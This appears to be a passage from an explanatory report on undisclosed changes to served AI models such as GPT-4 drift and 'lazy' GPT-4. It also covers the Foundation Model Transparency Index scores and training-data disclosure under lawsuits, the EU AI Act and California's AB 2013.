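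The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30 to stop the models from taking shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have no factor that small. If Chen and colleagues drew from the whole range, nearly all their composites had a small factor, which is easier to spot. The March version may therefore have been able to recognize easy composites but not hard ones, and the June version did not show even that ability when asked the same way.

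The programming result has a simpler explanation. In June, GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its programs, probably so that a chat window would display them neatly as code. LeetCode's judge treated the marks as part of the program and rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the July paper had never checked whether the code itself was correct. In the October version, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the programs again:

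| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Accepted without the extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4 had improved at these problems, even though its score had fallen by 42 points. The researchers still counted the change in its output as a fault, because they had asked for only code.

Formatting distorted other results too, sometimes lowering the March version's scores. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because the June version capitalized the first letter of the answer. In the Wikipedia task, the March version scored 1.2%, partly because the software running the searches could not read its replies. In one example, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the software returned an error.

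The happy-number task is better evidence that something besides formatting changed. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. (For 19, the steps are 82, 68, 100 and 1.) When the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. When they did, it scored 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but asking it to reason barely helped.

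Even this does not show that GPT-4 had lost the ability, because a different wording might have brought it back. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a talk that October that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. But neither group tried enough prompts on enough tasks to show that all of it remained.

For a company with a product built on GPT-4, the difference may not matter much. Software that ran GPT-4's programs directly would have started failing after the June update, even though the programs had improved. Many answers can also change while the average score changes little. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

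OpenAI partly conceded the point on July 20, a week after Welinder's denial. In an update to its June announcement, it wrote that most of its measurements had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". This seems to contradict Welinder's claim that every version is smarter, though he may have meant smarter on average. Willison, who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought the lack of release notes might matter more. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months in undocumented ways.

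### Daily tests of GPT-3.5

Comparing two snapshots shows how much a model changed but not when users started getting the new one. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, could estimate the date because, from March 5, they sent the alias gpt-3.5-turbo the same 1,000 questions three times a day, each with a request to explain the answer as if to a five-year-old. They measured what share of the words in its answers also appeared in reference answers. This share is a weak measure of quality because it only compares wording, but a sudden jump in it suggests that something in the service has changed.

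| Period in 2023 | Days recorded | Average score | Standard deviation | z-score against previous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 to March 23 | 18 | 0.2816 | 0.0035 | |
| March 24 to May 9 | 46 | 0.2965 | 0.0020 | 16.98 |
| May 10 to June 27 | 46 | 0.2960 | 0.0019 | −1.01 |
| June 28 to August 14 | 48 | 0.2457 | 0.0015 | −142.0 |
| August 15 to October 2 | 49 | 0.2457 | 0.0016 | 0.16 |

The z-score compares the difference between two averages with the amount of variation that chance would produce:

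z = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is a period's average, s its standard deviation and n its number of days. For the change on June 28, the difference is −0.0503 and the denominator is about 0.00035, which gives −142. (The paper prints the formula without the squares, but its results can be reproduced only with them.) A value above 2.58 or below −2.58 would be rare if nothing had changed. The researchers picked the dates of the two jumps after seeing the data, which makes a large value more likely, but not one anywhere near this size.

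The June jump came one day after the date OpenAI had given for moving the alias, so the method detected a known change. The March jump is harder to explain, because OpenAI's June announcement called that month's release "the first update to these models", which leaves no official new version to account for a change on March 24. OpenAI may have altered some other part of the served system, or something may have changed in how the researchers collected their data, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

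Tu and colleagues also ran 20 standard language tests every month. Sixteen of the 20 scores were lower in September than in March, so their table does not support their conclusion that most of ChatGPT's abilities improved over time. Many of the drops were tiny, but the score on questions about Wikipedia passages fell from 58.1% to 43.8%, and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.0% to 73.7%. Since the prompts stayed the same, some of these drops could come from changes in formatting or style, as with GPT-4's programs. The tests also covered only GPT-3.5, so they can't be used to confirm what people were saying about GPT-4.

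### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

On November 6 OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model that could take in much more text. By late November people were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy. One user quoted by Digital Trends asked for a table and got only its first three lines, and was told that a file was too long to convert.

OpenAI (2023) responded on December 8 from ChatGPT's account on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behavior can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. Some users were baffled, and one asked how a model could start behaving differently if nobody had changed it.

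OpenAI then explained in follow-up posts, which Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, that it did not think the model had changed itself. It said that a new version might do worse on only some prompts, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. If so, the model could have gotten worse with the November 11 update, as users suspected, and then stayed the same, as OpenAI said, while more people ran into the problem.

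OpenAI's statement covered only "the model", not the rest of the system used to serve it. One reply to the post suggested that GPT-4, when told the date, might be imitating people who work less in winter. This was a guess, but if it was right, the same weights could give different answers in December than in July.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, OpenAI also said that separate training runs could produce models with noticeably different personalities, writing styles and test results, even with the same data. It called training an "artisanal, multi-person effort" rather than a clean industrial process. If so, a developer can make a model worse at something without intending to, and a decline that users notice is not necessarily the result of cost-cutting.

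OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), published on January 25, announced the release of a new snapshot, gpt-4-0125-preview, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The following month, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive considered the problem much reduced. OpenAI's announcement did not explain the cause or give figures for how often either version left a task unfinished, so outsiders couldn't tell from it how bad the problem had been or how much the new version helped.

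### Snapshots and the system fingerprint

By the end of 2023 OpenAI offered developers two ways to deal with changes. The first was the dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0314 for the March version of GPT-4, which OpenAI promised not to change in ways that would affect its outputs. Snapshots also let developers test a new version before switching to it. On June 14, a day after the new snapshots came out, one developer complained that the June version of GPT-3.5 was much worse in French, as Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) reported. This was more useful than most complaints about ChatGPT because it named a version that OpenAI and others could test.

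Snapshots protect a customer only until the provider retires them. OpenAI first planned to switch off the March versions on September 13, 2023, but after protests it postponed the shutdown to June 2024 at the earliest. It kept gpt-4-0314 for much longer. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives shutdown dates of March 26, 2026 for that snapshot and October 23, 2026 for gpt-4-0613. Both dates have passed, so researchers can no longer use OpenAI's API to repeat Chen and colleagues' GPT-4 comparison.

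Customers who use an alias also depend on the provider's schedule, which can change. In November 2023 OpenAI said it would move the gpt-3.5-turbo alias to a new version on December 11, then withdrew the plan. Snapshots were available only through the API, so they didn't help ChatGPT users who wondered whether it had changed.

The second tool was the system fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI began returning with some API answers on November 6, 2023. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced an answer. Developers could use it with a seed, a number that makes the random choices in text generation mostly repeatable. If the request and the seed stayed the same but the fingerprint changed, OpenAI had changed something on its side, which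 it expected to do a few times a year.

OpenAI's own demonstration showed that developers still could not conclude from a new answer to an old question that the company had changed the system. OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with the same seed and with randomness set to zero. All five answers had the same fingerprint, but they included four different texts, from 72 to 113 tokens long.

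The fingerprint also did not show which part of the system had changed, or whether the change made the answers better or worse. It could change simply because the customer had altered a setting in the request. At first it worked for only two models, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106. Customers had to trust OpenAI to report it correctly because they couldn't inspect the servers. Outsiders later developed statistical tests that work from a model's answers instead. By October 2026 OpenAI's API reference listed both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated.

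## Measuring how much developers disclose, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton published the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4. The index scores each company out of 100 on how much it tells the public about its flagship model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

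*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index. A journal version came out in 2026, but no new edition of the index had appeared by early December. The 2025 scores cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they do not show what companies disclose about their current models.

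### How the scoring works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what went into building the model, such as data, labor and chips. 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. Each indicator has a published test. To get the point for data size, for example, a company must give the amount of training data to at least one significant figure.

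In 2023 the index team collected public information on ten companies itself, then let the companies contest their scores. The next year it asked companies to write reports answering every indicator, and 14 did. In 2025 only seven did, so the team wrote reports on six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For those six it also used an AI agent built on Claude to search for information, and people checked what the agent found. On average, the agent found information the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8.

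Two team members scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average by 9.7 points. A gap of a few points between two companies is therefore weak evidence that one discloses more than the other.

A point can also depend on small differences in wording. The first indicator covers how a company acquired its training data. Anthropic got the point for a sentence listing public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors and consenting users, and data it had generated itself. OpenAI gave a similar list but introduced it with "including", and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records a zero. On another indicator, Anthropic lost a point partly because "including" left it unclear whether its list was complete.

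Companies can earn some points by admitting that they don't do something. For example, a company that says it has no policy protecting outside researchers from lawsuits still gets the point for disclosure. The index measures disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a company behaves well.

### How the scores moved

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
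| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Among the companies new to the index in 2025, DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, but 46 is correct. Their average of 40.69 for 13 companies requires a total of 529 points, and the scores add up to that only if Anthropic has 46 and Meta has 31. The passage that gives Anthropic 43 also gives Meta 28. The comparison with OpenAI, which scored 35, confirms Anthropic's 46. The two companies got the same result on 85 indicators, and OpenAI alone got the point on two of the other 15. Anthropic alone must have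 got the point on the remaining 13, which puts it 11 points above OpenAI, at 46.

### What companies withheld about models and data

Four indicators cover the model itself: its basic properties, its detailed architecture, any model it derives from, and the time and computing power it needs for a specified task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four.

Those zeros slightly exaggerate the secrecy. To get the point for basic properties, a company must disclose all of the model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic objects that it publishes most of this and that the indicator should be split into parts. The objection is fair, since a company that hides only the size scores the same as one that hides everything. But Anthropic was withholding the size and architecture, which are harder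 for outsiders to find out than whether a model accepts images. OpenAI had published both for GPT-3. Of the eight companies whose flagship model was closed, only Writer got this point.

Companies disclosed even less about their data. Five indicators cover its size, languages and subject matter, whether any outside party has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for others to obtain the same data. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. No company, not even IBM, earned the separate point for reporting how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests. Brown and colleagues had measured that overlap for GPT-3 in 2020.

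AI21 Labs is on that list even though anyone can download its model. It got 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its data, but it would not say how much it used. It had given that figure the year before (1.2 trillion tokens). Writer, which keeps its weights private, got two of the five points for data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released their weights and got one point each, for disclosing how much data they used. IBM was the only open-weight developer to get all five.

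Open-weight developers still scored higher on average, at 50 against 35 for closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open-weight developers averaged about 30. Outsiders can't tell from a model's weights which texts it was trained on, so they depend on the developer to disclose them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none came with the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source models. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data and training code along with the weights.

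### Why a change log can leave out what users want to know

All 13 companies got the point for a change log, but six of them (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) did not get the point for a versioning protocol, which requires a company to explain how it labels, updates and retires versions and how it tells users. Amazon had been clearer in 2024, when it said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said that it "does not publicly disclose versioning protocols" for its newer Nova models.

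The change-log point requires a version-by-version record of "new features, fixes, or performance improvements". The record does not have to be complete or mention anything that got worse. The index team's sample answer for companies reports a 20-point improvement on a mathematics test. Anthropic earned its point with entries announcing the launch of Claude 4, image support for an older model and a more efficient way for Claude to use tools.

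Programmers need to know about such features, but many complaints from users are about changes made without a new version name. A company could keep this kind of log carefully and still never mention a new system prompt, a lower default reasoning effort or more heavily compressed weights. It also can't log a fault it hasn't noticed, such as the outdated software that made Azure ignore its customers' effort settings in 2025.

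Three indicators do cover parts of the served system. One gives a point for disclosing the model's quantization in each of the five main channels through which customers reach it. Anthropic declined to answer, calling the information proprietary. IBM got the point, and Wan and colleagues' totals imply that six other companies did too. The 13 companies earned 72 points on the eight release indicators, and the paper's counts for the other seven add up to 65, which leaves seven points for quantization.

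The other two indicators, on the system prompt and the intermediate tokens (the model's reasoning before it answers), belong to a group of four about how the model should behave. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM got all four points, and Mistral got none. Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI missed only one point, so each must have got the point for the system prompt, the intermediate tokens or both.

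Neither point guarantees much disclosure. A company can earn the point for system prompts by publishing the prompt for just one channel, so it could publish its chatbot's prompt and hide its programming tool's. Anthropic got the point for intermediate tokens even though, according to its change log, Claude 4 by default returns a summary of its reasoning and encrypts the full text.

None of the 100 indicators measures whether a company tells users when it changes the system prompt, quantization, routing or reasoning effort. The index is therefore much better evidence of secrecy about how companies build models than of unannounced changes like these.

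### How much disclosure really fell

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which houses the index, announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The 17-point drop in the average is weak evidence of a decline, because the 2025 edition asked different questions. Only 9 of its 100 indicators were the same as in 2024, 55 were new, and the other 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. The team also made several of the revised indicators harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously get a point for describing its model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

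The team also scored a different set of companies in 2025. Five of the 14 from 2024 were missing, and their scores must have averaged more than 60. The four new companies averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, about a third of the drop in the overall average. But that figure includes a 31-point rise by IBM, and the other eight fell by about 10 points on average.

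According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined and have no score. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports the index's team wrote averaged 25.

A company that writes its own report can include facts it has never published. In 2024 companies did this for 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of that year's gain. Fewer companies wrote reports in 2025, so some of that gain was likely to disappear even if companies' other publications had stayed the same.

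But the companies that didn't write reports also seem to have been less open in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. Anthropic is an exception. It outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta without writing its own report, although it replied in detail to the team's draft.

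Companies that stopped disclosing facts they used to disclose are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft's Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its data size, training compute, energy use and carbon emissions.

Some of the other examples in the paper are less convincing. It counts Meta as disclosing less about hardware because Meta once gave the number of chips (16,000) and now gives only their type and total running time (7.38 million chip-hours). The new figure is more useful for estimating training compute, because the number of chips does not show how long Meta used them. Mistral fell by 37 points partly because its flagship model went from open to closed weights. Several leading developers did become more secretive about particular facts, but the index can't reliably measure the change across the industry.

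### Why the largest developers have similar scores

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. They found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. The paper ranks the five fourth to eighth, but with the correct scores Meta comes ninth, one point behind DeepSeek, which is not a member.

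Five companies are too few to test this explanation, and some of the evidence counts against it. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of these five in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, which would be surprising if they were trying to protect their rankings. Companies with similar total scores can also disclose different things. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, while Meta matched each of the other members of the group on fewer than 70.

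Large AI companies may get middling scores simply because they have valuable technical secrets and also employ many people to write policies. They would then lose most of the points for how they build models and get many of the points for rules about using them. Anthropic got 3 of the 34 points on building its model but all 5 on its acceptable-use policy. Wan and colleagues also mention this pattern, and it would appear even if nobody at these companies cared about the index.

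Wan and colleagues also argue that secrecy is largely a company's own choice, because IBM scored 95 by disclosing almost everything while competing in the same market. Stanford CRFM has partnerships with both IBM and Google, which they disclose and say did not affect the scores. But a company with a much more expensive model and many consumer customers may have more to lose from openness and less to gain. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, and Writer puts its model's cost at $7 million to $8 million. Both sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask what went into a product.

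That could explain why OpenAI and Google hide their models' size and training compute, which Google says could help competitors work out its methods. But it does not explain why Amazon, Meta and xAI had no adequate public account of how they label, update and retire model versions, since they could publish one without revealing how they trained them.

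## Training data: secrecy, lawsuits and disclosure laws, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a system card of more than 300 pages, less than one of which describes the training data.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company trained the model on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (data generated by other models). It removed duplicates and filtered the data. Its web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, follows website owners' instructions for crawlers and skips pages that need a password. Anthropic names no datasets and gives no amounts, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had a table of five sources with an amount for each. Anthropic also doesn't say which datasets it paid for, which models produced the synthetic data or when it stopped collecting.

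OpenAI and Google have published short statements to comply with a California law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five paragraphs long and covers all its systems together. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the total only as "trillions of tokens", which could mean two trillion or several hundred trillion, and doesn't name any partners or datasets.

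*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google also has one brief statement for all its generative AI, from Search and YouTube to Gemini. In the passage the paper quotes, Google says its datasets may include copyrighted material, used "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". That covers both work Google has paid for and work it believes it can use for free, so an author can't tell which applies to their own. Google also says some datasets include personal information, but in that passage it doesn't say whether this means people's conversations with Gemini.

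OpenAI says that it trains on users' content and that users can opt out. The data section of Anthropic's card doesn't mention users' conversations, although the company trains on some of them. Anthropic's separate notice on model training lists chats that users submit as feedback, those flagged for breaking its rules, and those from users who have opted in.

Anthropic has also changed its default for training on users' chats. Under an older privacy policy, Anthropic promised not to train on chats unless the user opted in or reported them, or the company flagged them for review. Under a newer version recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such policies, Anthropic may train on chats unless the user opts out. Business customers are still excluded unless they opt in. Anthropic disclosed the new default, but people who read only the system card would not know that their conversations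 might be training data.

### Why companies guard their data

Copyright is the most expensive risk. In the United States, a court can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work copied illegally, and up to $150,000 if the copying was willful. A training set can contain hundreds of thousands of books, so a company that discloses a legally risky source could give copyright holders grounds for a claim worth billions. Privacy law creates a similar problem for personal information.

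Companies prefer to justify this secrecy by citing competition. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" when it sued California in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That argument is weaker for the best-known sources than for how a company mixes its data. Every large developer knew that pirate libraries existed, so a company that hid its use of one was protecting little technical information.

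### What came out in court

The lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic* added a lot to the company's own account of its training data. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. The company had to give them evidence, and Judge William Alsup described some of it in a June 2025 ruling. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, mostly from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

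Readers could not have learned this from Anthropic's descriptions of its data. Its notice on model training mentions "physical texts" as an example of third-party datasets, but few people would guess this could mean buying and cutting up books on such a scale.

Judge Alsup ruled that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally, but not on pirated ones (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several appeals followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

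The settlement covers about 500,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Anthropic would have owed $375 million for the same works at the usual legal minimum of $750 each, and $75 billion at the maximum for willful copying. The count is far below seven million because many files were duplicates and a book had to meet several conditions, including registration with the US Copyright Office.

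Anthropic is paying for downloading, storing and copying the pirated collections, so the size of the payment doesn't show how much any version of Claude learned from them. The settlement also ended the case before a trial that might have revealed more. But it gave authors a public list of the covered works that they could search for their own titles, something no leading developer had offered voluntarily.

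Authors have also obtained information from OpenAI through *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit that began in 2023, in which a court allowed their side to inspect training data. Shen and colleagues warn that an inspector would probably search for exact phrases from a book, and so miss a paraphrase or a translation. What inspectors see also usually stays confidential unless it appears in a public court filing. The public learned of OpenAI's Library Genesis downloads only from such a filing, about seven years after they took place.

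A company also can't predict the consequences of admitting that it trained on copyrighted work, because courts have not settled whether such training is legal. In a suit by 13 authors, a judge ruled that Meta's training was fair use, so it did not need their permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reported that the authors asked to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different answers.

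### What the EU and California require

Lawsuits reveal facts late, and only about companies that get sued. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have tried to get some of the same information from every developer in advance.

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a general-purpose model. Companies fill in a standard form, published in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's law, AB 2013, has no form but lists 12 subjects that a developer must cover on its website. Counsel Stack's *California § 3111* reproduces the list in full.

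| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI that the public in California can use, paid or free |
| What is covered | New models since August 2, 2025; older models by August 2, 2027 | Systems released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022 |
| Amount of data | One of three size bands for each type, such as text or images | Number of data points, in general ranges or estimates |
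| Sources | Names of large public datasets and of the websites crawled most | A high-level account of the sources or owners |
| Bought or licensed data | Whether the provider licensed data from rights holders | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Users' data | Whether the provider trained on users' interactions | Whether the data include personal or aggregate consumer information |
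| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $2,500 per violation, under a general law on unfair competition |

The EU form requires more detail about websites. A large company must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The form requires much less detail about the amount of data, which companies report in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion, would be in the same band as a model trained on 30 times as much.

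The Commission also protected trade secrets. If a company gets a private dataset from a third party other than the rights holders, it has to name the dataset only if its use is already publicly known, and otherwise a general description is enough. This makes sense for a dataset the company paid a lot to commission, but it means the form is least informative about the sources that outsiders are least likely to discover.

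AB 2013 has no separate exception for trade secrets, but its vague requirements give developers some protection. Shen and colleagues traced how the bill changed as companies objected to it. Lawmakers replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges instead of exact numbers. They also exempted AI used only for security or for flying aircraft, and national defense AI that only a federal agency can use. Small companies and developers of open-weight models still have to comply.

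The two laws also differ in who enforces them. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU law since August 2, 2026. It checks whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but not whether the company used a particular book or song, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, though the state's Justice Department has asked for money to do so. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might rationally risk a penalty of $2,500 per violation rather than publish evidence for a copyright suit.

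### What companies have published

Leading developers were slow to comply with the EU law. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the requirement took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that both releases included short descriptions of their data, with far less detail than the form requires. The leading companies' summaries were still missing in March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press.

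The threat of fines seems to have increased disclosure. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 39 summaries by August 7, shortly after enforcement began. By early December they had found 80, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, but they thought another 46 models needed one. Those 46 include four of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM had the highest score in the 2025 transparency index. AIAL calls the list preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since companies often put them where the researchers had trouble finding them.

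AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

The grades depend on AIAL's own standards, and its researchers openly want stricter disclosure, so their specific findings are more useful. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most companies named Common Crawl, but not which version they used. Anthropic gave an end date for collecting "some data" but not for the rest. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in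 lawsuits. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments, but Anthropic's summaries did not show whether it had crawled Reddit.

Concern about competitors does not easily explain why the Common Crawl version was left out. Anyone can download the archive, and a competitor would gain little from knowing which month's copy a company used. But a website owner could use that information to check whether the copy contained the site's pages. Fear of legal claims is a better explanation, although the omission could also be carelessness.

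Maynard, who has compiled the EU summaries into a dataset, thinks the form limits what a summary can reveal. The size bands do limit it, but the developers of Apertus earned top grades with the same form, so developers can disclose much more in it than the largest companies have. A full answer was much easier for the Apertus developers because they had already released the model's data.

OpenAI's California statement also covers nearly every required subject while revealing very little. OpenAI gives the purpose of its data (helping its systems "better understand human language and the world"), the amount (trillions of tokens), the types, and when collection began (about 2018). It says the data may include copyrighted work and personal information. Its answers are weakest on who owns the data and whether OpenAI bought or licensed it, since they mention only data that the company works with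 third parties to access.

OpenAI says it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, though it published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. It may be counting only the systems that AB 2013 covers, which are those released in 2022 or later, but it doesn't explain the date.

According to Shen and colleagues, Anthropic's California statement is more detailed than OpenAI's or Google's and tries to cover every subject in the law, but is still too general to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argued from the statement's formatting that Claude had written it, and that Anthropic was not taking the law seriously. Formatting is weak evidence of who wrote a document. A statement written by Claude could still be accurate, and whether anyone outside the company can check it matters more than who wrote it.

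### xAI's case against California

xAI argues that AB 2013 violates the US Constitution in two main ways. By making the company describe its data, it says, California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. It also says that the state would be taking its trade secrets without paying for them, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. It adds that the law is too vague to follow.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The outcome depends largely on how strictly courts examine the law. Bernal treated the summaries like the facts on a product label, as commercial speech that a state can regulate fairly easily. xAI wants the strictest test, which would require California to prove that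 the law serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

xAI appealed. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remained in force, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The panel is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the case. Even if xAI wins there, the main constitutional questions will go back to Bernal.

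California says xAI has not identified a single trade secret that the law would make it publish. xAI has already posted a summary that names only broad groups of data. If that summary satisfies the law, xAI has complied without revealing much, which weakens its trade-secret argument. xAI can reply that nobody knows whether the summary is enough, because the law introduces its list of required disclosures with "including, but not limited to" and the state could demand more later. Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, seemed to share that concern when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

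### Whether a summary answers the suspicion

California argues that the summaries help people choose between AI products. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports the law for a similar reason in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues that the public knows too little about systems it increasingly relies on, and that companies control most of the information. xAI replies that consumers would gain little, and that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect.

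The published statements partly support xAI's first point. In OpenAI's statement and the quoted part of Google's, both companies disclose that they may use copyrighted work and personal information, which gives consumers no reason to choose one over the other. But statements this general can hardly help a competitor either. A summary would have to be more specific to be useful to consumers, and xAI's objection would then be stronger.

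Authors and artists usually want to know whether a company used their work. Shen and colleagues use the term "membership access" for a system that lets a person submit a book or a web page and get a yes or no. None of the laws they reviewed requires it. An illustrator might learn from a company's summary that it collected images from the public internet during certain years, but would still have to prove in court that the company copied a particular drawing. AIAL also objects that when companies don't identify their crawlers, website owners can't block them.

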